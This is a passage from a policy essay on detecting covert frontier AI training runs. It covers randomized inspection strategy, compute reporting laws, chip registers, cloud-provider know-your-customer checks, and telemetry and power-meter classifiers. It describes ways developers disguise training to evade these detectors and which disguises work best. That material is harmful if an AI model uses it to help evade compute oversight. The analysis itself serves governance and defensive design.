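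The index also rates each candidate alone, and the Florida result suggests that this is the wrong way to pick a set. Chip sellers rank third, but they and the chip makers both miss runs on chips that are already installed. After choosing the chip makers, a designer using the greedy method would add whoever catches the most runs that the chip makers miss. That is probably staff, then cloud providers, because both can notice an undeclared run inside a known data center where no chips have changed hands. So it may be better to add cloud providers before sellers and utilities, even though those score higher on the index.

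### When the violator knows where the sentinels are

All of the disease studies assume that the disease does not react to being watched. If so, it can make sense to concentrate all surveillance on one target. *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017) studied citrus diseases that insects carry from tree to tree, and found that inspectors generally minimize their costs by sampling either the trees or the insects, not both. This works because a bacterium doesn't shift to the trees when inspectors start catching insects, whereas a developer would move its training to wherever inspectors weren't looking.

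A violator gains little from knowing which suppliers are watched if it has no alternative to them. If a project must buy new chips from one of a few makers, the authority can watch those makers openly and permanently. Secrecy matters more when sources can replace one another, as cloud providers, resellers, building sites and countries can, because a violator who knows which ones are watched can switch to the others.

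A simple game shows how to choose which site to inspect. A developer can train at a large site, where success is worth 10, or at a small, less efficient site, where it is worth 5. The authority can inspect only one site during the run, and an inspection always detects a run there. For now, assume that a developer who is caught loses the gain but faces no other penalty.

| Chance that the authority inspects the large site | Expected value of a run at the large site | Expected value of a run at the small site | Best the developer can do |
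|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 67% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If the authority always inspects the large site, the developer uses the small one and is never caught. If it tosses a coin, the developer uses the large site and escapes half the time. The authority does best when the two sites are equally attractive to the developer. If the large site is worth 10 to the developer, the small one is worth 5, and p is the chance of inspecting the large site, this requires (1 − p) × 10 = p × 5, which gives p = 2/3. More generally, the chance of inspecting each site should be its value divided by the sum of the two values.

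A penalty makes random inspection more effective. As the previous section explained, deterrence requires the chance of being caught to be at least gain ÷ (gain + penalty). With a penalty of 10, this is 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percent, at the large site and 5 ÷ 15, or 33 percent, at the small one. These add up to 83 percent, which is less than 100 percent, so a single inspection assigned at random can deter a run at either site. If the inspection were always at the large site, the developer could train at the small one without being caught.

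The authority needs more inspectors if the required chances of inspection add up to more than 100 percent, which is the most that one inspection can provide. With a penalty of 5, the two chances would have to be 67 and 50 percent, or 117 percent in total. If the penalty is 10 but inspectors miss one run in five, each chance has to be a quarter higher than if they missed none, and the total is 104 percent.

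The authority should publish the odds, because the risk at the small site won't deter a developer who doesn't know about it, but nobody should learn the result of the draw in advance. This partly resolves the tension between deterring violators and hiding the network's weak points.

In practice the authority won't know exactly what each site is worth to a developer, and it will have hundreds of sites instead of two. It can still apply the principle by giving every site some chance of inspection and raising that chance where a run would be more valuable.

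### How much to leave to chance

The best field evidence on this question comes from drunk-driving checkpoints. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment the researchers ran with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Each local police chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations, chosen at random, always put their checkpoint on the best road, while others moved it among the three on random days. Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The number of drunk drivers caught per night also fell over time at the fixed checkpoints but held steady at the rotating ones, which suggests that drivers had learned to avoid the fixed ones.

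Banerjee and colleagues used the results to model how drivers learn, then calculated the best way to use 20 checkpoints. When enforcement is new and drivers don't expect police on the minor roads, 12 of the 20 should go there. When drivers already know the usual pattern, only 2 should. Most drunk drivers prefer the main road, so news spreads fastest from checkpoints there. But some checkpoints have to stay on the minor roads, or drivers would switch to those roads immediately.

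A covert developer differs from these drivers in ways that make 10 percent look like a minimum. Drivers go out repeatedly, and one who meets a checkpoint on the main road becomes more wary of the other roads too. A developer may make one very valuable attempt after studying the network for months, so it has far more reason than a driver to seek out the least watched site.

Random checks also test the ranking itself. If inspectors visit only high-ranked sites, every violation they find will be at a high-ranked site, and the ranking will seem correct whether or not it is. Farm-subsidy rules that the UK inherited from the EU guard against this. For some payments, inspectors must choose 20 to 25 percent of the minimum number of farms they must inspect at random and the rest by risk, and then compare the two groups every year.

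A new AI sentinel network resembles Rajasthan at the start of the campaign, because it has no record and developers will not expect checks at most sites. It could reasonably begin by putting about half of its movable effort, such as site visits and reseller audits, into lower-ranked points. It could then lower that share toward a quarter as random checks confirmed or corrected the ranking.

Even if a quarter of visits are random, coverage is thin. Suppose there are 100 sites and the authority can make 40 visits a year. It assigns 30 visits to the ten riskiest sites and draws the other 10 from the full list. Each low-ranked site then has about a 10 percent chance of a visit in a year, and less than a 4 percent chance during a 4.5-month run. That is too low to deter a developer whose gain equals the penalty, since deterrence would then require a 50 percent chance of being caught. Random visits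 at this rate can show that a ranking is wrong, but deterring runs at low-ranked sites would take many more visits or other information about which sites to inspect.

The draws should also be independent, so that a site visited last week is as likely as any other to be visited this week. If the authority never returned within six months, a developer could start a 4.5-month run the day after the inspectors left and finish before they came back. The olive grove advice was different because inspectors there learned little by returning soon to the same plants, but plants can't time their behavior around inspections as developers can.

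## Requiring developers and chip owners to report their compute

An authority that can make only 40 visits a year needs other information about where to look. It can get some by requiring developers and chip owners to report their compute. A developer planning a covert run won't report it, but each honest report accounts for some of the world's chips, so the authority can concentrate its search on the rest.

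### Two reports about the same chips

In one kind of report, a developer declares a training run. In the other, an owner declares its chips, whatever they are doing. The two are often different companies, because many developers rent. For a network that has to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, the two reports might look like this:

| | Developer's report | Owner's report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Holding 500 or more H100-equivalents |
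| Contents | Expected FLOP, sites, number of chips, start and end dates | Chip types, serial numbers, locations, main users |
| Deadline | 30 days before training starts, then every quarter | 30 days after buying, selling or moving chips, then every quarter |
| Penalty | A fine that outweighs the benefit of staying silent | A fine, and no new chips until the owner reports |

These terms are suggestions, and no country has adopted them. The developer's trigger is a tenth of the target size, which allows for runs that grow beyond the original plan. The owner's trigger depends on how many chips an evader needs. The slowest run considered earlier used 2,000 H100s for 24 months. With a trigger of 500, its developer would have to find at least five owners who each stayed below it. A trigger of more than 16 chips, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, would raise that to 125 owners, but many university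 departments would then have to report too.

The authority can check the two reports against each other. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did and inspectors verify it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose an owner declares 20,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent efficiency, they can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Developers declare 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training at the site, and the owner's records show another 3 × 10²⁵ spent on answering customers' questions. That leaves 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained. The chips may have been idle part of the time, but this is also enough for a training run above the EU's reporting threshold. A dishonest owner could hide the gap by reporting 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of customer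 use instead of 3 × 10²⁵, so the records are weak evidence unless inspectors test samples of them.

### The rules in December 2026

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires owners to declare their chips. US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required reports from both developers and chip owners, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Owners had to report any cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on numerical precision. Even the one-month run considered earlier, which uses 48,000 chips, would have fallen below that threshold.

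The current laws apply to developers:

| Law | Trigger | Contents | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model for the EU market above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice that the model meets the threshold, with evidence | Two weeks after it does, or after the developer learns that it will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Release date, intended uses and, from large developers, risk assessments | On or before release | $1 million per violation |
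| New York's RAISE Act: registration, from January 1, 2027 | Work in New York on a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, by a developer with revenue over $500 million | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Before the work, then every two years | $1,000 a day |

The EU rule comes closest to a declaration of a training run. Developers book their chips well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose the fines in the table (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

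The office is small for the job, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also still depends on what companies choose to publish. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

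*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, counts anyone who has started training a model of this size as a "frontier developer", but the main report is due only when the developer releases the model. Every three months, large developers (those with revenue over $500 million) must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

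New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) largely copies California's definitions and duties but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also adds registration, which opened in November. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current registration. The form's listed contents include nothing about computing, and one registration covers every run for two years. But the state office can decide what else the form must contain, so it may be able to ask about planned training runs without a new law.

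Illinois has passed a similar law, which is expected to start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Congress may override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override them and give Washington the power to block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December. Writing then in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought a federal standard was possible. China's 2023 measures on generative AI instead require registration of public services that could influence opinion, regardless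 of how much computing went into the model.

These laws leave a large gap. A start-up with little revenue could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model outside New York and keep it for its own use. New York would require no registration, California would require no report before release, and the EU would require notice only if the model were meant for its market. The run would be secret but not covert, because nobody had a duty to declare it. New York's law would also not cover a government's own project, because it applies only to nongovernmental organizations.

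### How the penalties and thresholds compare

New York's registration penalty is tiny next to the cost of training. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on 10,700 H100s for 4.5 months costs about $70 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Over that time, the penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $137,000. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* allows up to $1 million more for a first failure to submit a required document, and up to $3 million for later ones. If the developer values the run only at its cost, then by the deterrence formula given earlier, a total penalty of $1.1 million would deter only if the chance of being caught were at least 98 percent.

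The EU's fine deters big companies much more effectively than start-ups. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, so a 10 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. For a start-up with no turnover, the maximum is €15 million, and the chance of being caught would have to be roughly 80 percent. A fine based on the size of the training run would work better than one based on the size of the company.

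The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, which is a thousandth of the EU's threshold and a ten-thousandth of California's. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would require a license from 10²⁵ FLOP, the same level as the EU's threshold.

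But those two proposals would also regulate clusters by speed, one starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and the other at 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s). This departs further from current law than the FLOP thresholds do, because it would also cover chip owners.

No treaty body exists yet to receive such reports. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the EU backs the initiative despite American resistance to international rules.

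### Finding owners who do not report

Sellers' records can expose an owner who stays silent. If every seller reports who bought its chips and every owner reports what it holds, the authority can subtract one from the other:

unexplained chips = chips received − chips declared − chips resold to a named buyer − chips scrapped with proof

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts and call the difference "material unaccounted for". In this invented example, a factory sells 100,000 chips to companies A, B and C, and B resells some to D.

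| Company | Received | Declared | Resold | Scrapped | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 49,000 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 30,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20,000 | No report | Unknown | Unknown | 20,000 |
| D | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C has told the authority nothing, but it is now the obvious company to inspect. It may only have missed the deadline, or it may have sold the chips. If it sold them, it has to name the buyer, and the authority can then ask the buyer about them.

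Real figures are much less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on Epoch AI's estimates, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

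If each were as fast as an H100, a million missing chips could carry out more than 90 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, each lasting 4.5 months. To leave too few chips for even one such run, the register would have to account for all but 10,700 of the 20.2 million, or 99.95 percent. To leave too few for the 24-month run with 2,000 chips, it would have to account for 99.99 percent. Epoch AI accounted for 78 percent without legal powers, so compulsory reports should do considerably better, but they are unlikely to rule out a hidden cluster by themselves.

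Locations are harder to establish than owners. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked just for large sites. Owners' reports would help most here, because a sales record usually gives a company's name but not the building where the chips end up.

The rules for scrapped chips matter because, if owners could write off 5 percent of their chips each year without evidence, a million chips a year could disappear from a register of 20.2 million. The authority should therefore ask owners to hand over scrapped chips or have an inspector watch their destruction.

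Chips sold before the register began are another weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of them to enter through declarations when countries join an agreement. If the tracking of new chips then works, the authority has to search only for older chips, which is much easier than also keeping up with new production.

The method also relies on sellers and buyers having different interests. If one government controls the chip factory, the seller and the buyer, it can make all their figures agree even when they are false. More paperwork would not fix this, so inspectors would have to count chips at the factory.

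### Making silence informative

Disease networks often require sites to report even when they have found nothing. Clinics that watch for polio, for example, send in a regular "zero report" if they have seen no suspected cases. Without these reports, health officials could not tell a healthy district from one where the clinic had closed.

Owners and developers could do the same each quarter. Suppose sellers' records list 1,000 companies with enough chips to matter, and five of them are hiding a training run. If only companies with something to declare must report, perhaps 50 do so and 950 stay silent. A silent company then has about a 0.5 percent chance of hiding a run, which is too low to justify an investigation.

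Now suppose every company must either report a run or sign a statement that it has none. About 2 percent of the honest companies, or 20, miss the deadline. Of the five that are hiding runs, two stay silent and three sign false statements. That leaves 22 silent companies, 9 percent of which are hiding runs. If a reminder brings in 18 of the 20 honest ones, only four silent companies remain, which is few enough to visit, and half of them are hiding runs.

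The three that lied escaped this test, but each now has a named manager who signed a false statement, which is easier to prosecute than a missing form. Colleagues who know about the run can also tell that the statement is false.

The quarterly summaries in California and New York fall short of this. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment may have nothing to send. The US Commerce Department came closer in 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports under the revoked order. Companies that had reported earlier but no longer had anything to declare would have had to confirm that. The department never finalized the rule.

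### What reporting costs the reporter

Countries have a legal duty to tell the WHO about serious outbreaks within 24 hours, but they often delay. One reason is that reporting an outbreak can hurt a country's trade. After the H1N1 influenza outbreak of 2009, Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by over 60 percent. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) argues that a government that withholds information may be responding rationally to such risks. The WHO cannot promise to protect governments from these risks, since over 30 percent of governments violated its travel recommendations during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

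Meningitis in Africa is a rare case where we can see what happens when the consequences of reporting change. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination of pilgrims. African governments then had a reason not to report outbreaks, because doing so could bring closer scrutiny of their citizens. In 1996, after an epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa, the WHO helped set up a scheme that gave governments a reason to report, by supplying subsidized vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a set level.

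*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses reports that 54 African countries made to the WHO. Its main analysis covers 1980 to 2002 and measures the yearly change in the share of countries that reported any meningitis. It uses measles reports for comparison because neither policy concerned measles.

Under the pilgrimage rule, an additional 5.0 percent of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year. After the vaccine scheme began, 6.2 percent more countries reported it each year. Measles reporting did not change significantly at either point. When Laxminarayan and colleagues measured the meningitis trends relative to measles, the drop shrank to 3.4 percent and was only weakly significant, while the later rise grew slightly to 6.6 percent. So the evidence that help encourages reporting is stronger than the evidence that the threat of restrictions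 suppresses it.

Both changes were greatest outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. A sudden report of no cases from a country inside the belt would not have been believable. Countries with few past cases could more easily claim to have none, and they responded most to the incentives.

Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect. The WHO standardized its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began, which could have raised the numbers. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole rise, because better methods should have helped most inside the belt. The study also measures only whether governments reported any cases, so it cannot detect outbreaks they hid.

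Chip registers could leave more owners, like the belt countries, unable to plausibly deny what they have. If sellers' records show that a company bought 20,000 chips, it cannot plausibly sign a statement that it has none. Incentives to report would matter most for owners who can still plausibly deny having chips, such as small owners, holders of smuggled chips and states that make their own.

### Penalties, amnesties and confidentiality

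A developer with a lawful run has little reason to hide it unless declaring it is costly, for example because it delays the work or reveals plans to rivals. Let R be that cost, B any benefit of declaring, p the chance that the authority discovers an undeclared run, and F the fine. Declaring is the better choice when:

F ≥ (R − B) ÷ p

If declaring costs $20 million and brings no benefit, and the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the fine must be at least $67 million to make declaring worthwhile. If confidentiality cuts the cost to $8 million, a fine of $27 million is enough. If declaring also brings a benefit worth $5 million, the required fine falls to $10 million.

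When p, the probability of detecting a failure to report, is close to zero, no realistic fine is large enough to deter it. Halliday, Daborn and colleagues (2012), in *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, similarly conclude that where officials cannot detect unreported cases of animal disease, penalties are unlikely to work and make farmers less willing to cooperate. The authority should therefore build the chip register before it relies on heavy fines.

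The reward for reporting should be something that only a developer with a large project needs, just as only a country with an epidemic needed vaccine. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that join their treaty. For companies, the authority could let sellers deliver new chips only to buyers whose reports are up to date. This costs little and would matter most to the fastest-growing developers, but it wouldn't matter to a developer that already has all the chips it needs.

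These incentives will not persuade a developer to declare a forbidden run, because declaring it would mean giving up the project. They can only encourage developers to declare lawful runs, which leaves fewer unexplained chips among which someone could hide a forbidden one.

People who have already broken the rules need a different offer, because nobody will confess if the penalty is the same as for being caught. Suppose the owner of smuggled chips has a 30 percent chance of being caught and would lose $100 million if that happened. The expected loss from hiding is $30 million, so the owner will come forward only if doing so costs less than that.

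A full amnesty is most useful when a register opens, because the chance of being caught is lowest then. It should be brief and cover the possession of chips but not a training run still in progress. Owners who expect a second amnesty will wait for it, so those who confess later should face some penalty, though always a smaller one than if they were caught. But an amnesty rewards smugglers, which governments that enforce export controls may find hard to accept.

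The penalty for late reporting should grow with time, because a flat fine gives a developer who has already missed the deadline no further reason to report. New York's daily charge does grow this way, but the amount is far too small.

Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for developers and chip owners. California and New York both exempt reports on incidents and internal risks from their public-records laws and restrict access to the internal-risk reports. International reports will need at least as much protection. In the 2000s Indonesia shared samples of H5N1 bird flu through a WHO network, but it stopped after finding that the samples had gone beyond the network without its consent and that companies were patenting modified strains. Lencucha and Bandara describe how the WHO responded in 2011 with a framework that promised fairer access to vaccines in return for samples.

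A treaty body would face similar suspicion if a rival state could use its chip register to plan export controls or choose targets for an attack. The body could keep locations and training plans secret but publish the names of the companies that have filed, as New York will do for registered developers. Chip sellers could then see which of their customers were missing from the list.

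## Using signals from cloud providers

A chip register shows who owns a chip but not who is using it. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which monitor their machines to bill customers and fix faults. A provider can therefore notice a training run on its machines even if the developer never reports it and no chips change owners.

### What a provider knows without reading a customer's code

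For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what data they already collect.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it shows | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses, devices | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
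| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many machines are working on one job | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip's processors and memory are | Some do | What kind of work the chips are doing | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
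| Code, training data, model settings | No | Exactly what the customer is doing | Does not apply |

Billing records alone can clear most customers. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Even at their full 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips could perform only 1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP the network is meant to detect, so the rental could be part of a full-size run but not all of one.

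Few customers rent enough chips for frontier training, and the provider can look at how those customers' machines are running. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to keep a very large number of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet.

They rule out letting providers read customers' code and data, because confidentiality is part of what customers pay for. Without that access, a provider can probably tell that a customer is training a large model, and roughly how large, but it can't tell what data the customer is using or what the model will be able to do.

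### From keeping records to reporting

Heim and colleagues propose that the law require providers to run know-your-customer checks on customers who rent at frontier scale, establishing and recording who they are. Providers would also record the computing these customers used, check it against what they had declared, and cut off those who broke the rules.

Most of these records would stay with the provider unless an authority had legal grounds to ask for them, but a very large training run could trigger a report automatically. If the machines seemed to be doing a different kind of work from what the customer had declared, the provider would ask for an explanation and could then refer the case to the regulator. The provider could also withhold the machines until the developer proved that it had notified the government of a planned run. Heim and colleagues present this as a concept for debate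 and leave the international legal questions largely open.

The timing of providers' reports matters as much to a sentinel network as their content. A covert run on rented chips may be over within weeks, so quarterly reports would often arrive after the run had ended. Reporting when a customer books the machines would work better.

### Know-your-customer rules in the United States

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers. The proposal would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but this reporting requirement lost its basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

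More recent American duties come from export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. One condition is that the recipient run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

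A broader rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, 2026. Since 2009, the bureau had held that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. The new rule is meant to close that route, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

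Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new license requirement for exporters of advanced chips. They need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

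Whether these rules apply depends on where the customer's parent company is based, regardless of what the customer is computing. A company based in Texas or France could rent 50,000 chips for a secret training run without triggering the November rule. The rule does give data center operators a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, and an authority would need the same information to connect one customer's jobs at several providers.

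### Linking jobs across accounts and providers

A provider that looks at each job separately can miss a large run made up of smaller pieces. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to add the pieces together. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record the size, speed and network traffic of each job without seeing the customer's code or data.
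- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer codes in place of names.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The method begins by sorting jobs. If the customer says a job is for training, the provider records it as training. Otherwise the provider compares the job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reaches all three counts as training, one that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training", and one that reaches none counts as something else. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10²⁴, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ used in Executive Order 14110, because several jobs may belong to one training run.

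The program next collects all of a customer's jobs that might be training. It adds up the compute of jobs that follow one another, and of jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If any combination reaches the legal limit, it flags the customer for inspection. For example, a customer might run jobs of 5 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at three providers in one year. Each job is below the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁶.

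The program also flags a customer whose combined jobs use computing power too quickly, even if the total is still small. Seferis and Fist would set this limit so low that anyone staying under it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the chip speed and efficiency used earlier, the limit would be between 1,000 and 1,300 H100s. Even the slow 24-month run on 2,000 chips would exceed it, and the authority would know within days. Many lawful projects would exceed it too, which Seferis and Fist accept because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed run. The authority could skip inspecting customers whose jobs match a declared run.

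The method guards against developers who split up a run or make it look like other work. Seferis and Fist argue that neither tactic removes the computing that training needs, so the run still shows up in the totals. They admit that the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, with hardly any data passing between them. The experiments they cite still needed noticeable traffic and involved far smaller models. But developers may learn to spread training over distant sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, so a designer should not rely on this traffic staying easy to see.

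A more immediate weakness is that the program adds up jobs by customer, so it won't combine jobs from two accounts if nobody knows they have the same owner. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately controls a company. These checks are expensive, but few customers rent at this scale.

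Sharing reports between providers may be even harder. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common body. They have not tested the method on real providers' records, so they support it only by reasoning about what a developer could do.

### How well a program can recognize training

Linking works only if each provider can recognize a job that might be training. Simple thresholds on size and speed will flag many lawful jobs. A workload classifier, a program that uses signals such as power draw to judge whether chips are training a model, could narrow them down. Heim and colleagues cite one that was 95 percent accurate at telling apart ten types of AI model, but they warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

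In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could detect AI training even when it was deliberately disguised. They ran 1,404 workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip, from laptop to data center hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs (nearly half of them disguised), 352 used already trained models, and 185 did other work such as scientific computing or video processing. The chips' built-in sensors recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings does not slow the chips down or expose the customer's data.

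The classifier labeled 30-second stretches of these readings with 98.2 percent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. If covert runs are rare, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than detections. On undisguised work, the classifier was at least 99 percent accurate, even on chip models it had not been trained on.

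In each of five rounds of tests, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier always recognized a type of disguise once it had seen examples. To test it on unfamiliar types, they left one type at a time out of its training data, and its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent. The hardest disguises to detect exploited knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, and it caught only 43 to 87 percent of these when they were unfamiliar.

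So a provider should keep the details of its classifier secret and retrain it often. Because examples help so much, providers would also benefit from sharing the disguises they discover, and the central body that links jobs could distribute them.

The largest machines in the study had eight chips, while even the slowest covert run considered earlier needs about 2,000. Encouragingly, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that used several chips together. Rahman and Tajdari think the traffic between chips gives it more evidence. Nobody knows yet whether this would hold for thousands of chips.

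A classifier also cannot distinguish lawful training from unlawful training, and most training is lawful. The authority should look for large jobs that resemble training but that no developer has declared. A provider can find these jobs only by comparing the classifier's results with bookings and declarations.

### Reading a data center's power meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead looks for training in a datacentre's power draw, which requires no access to the chips. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The whole building's power draw rises and falls with the cycle. Answering users' questions also produces large swings, but without a steady rhythm.

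The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so a program that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues use a tracking method developed for sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It divides the power readings into short overlapping frames and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so the data available from the public grid, which is recorded much less often, can't be used.

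In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings, and the method still caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective concealment they found hid up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method caught 87 percent of runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day. Watching for longer would not catch all the rest, because about one run in eight showed almost no rhythm.

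In a small experiment, a developer concealing its training this way needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. If the same held at frontier scale, the 4.5-month run would need about 20,700 H100s instead of 10,700, and 33 megawatts instead of 17. The developer would be harder to catch with the power meter but easier to catch through chip sales or satellite images.

These results are less certain than those of Rahman and Tajdari because they come from a mathematical model of a data center, not a real one. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the model on published measurements, but they had to build the question-answering part themselves and have not checked it against real data. Other work with a regular cycle, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also set off an alarm. The meter will also pick up the rhythms of any small models that a site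 has permission to train.

### Why providers might report too little or too much

A provider could earn about $70 million by renting out the chips for a 4.5-month covert run. It may lose that income if it reports the customer, so without a legal duty it has good reason not to look closely. Banks had a similar incentive to overlook money laundering, and governments responded by requiring them to report suspicious transactions and fining those that didn't.

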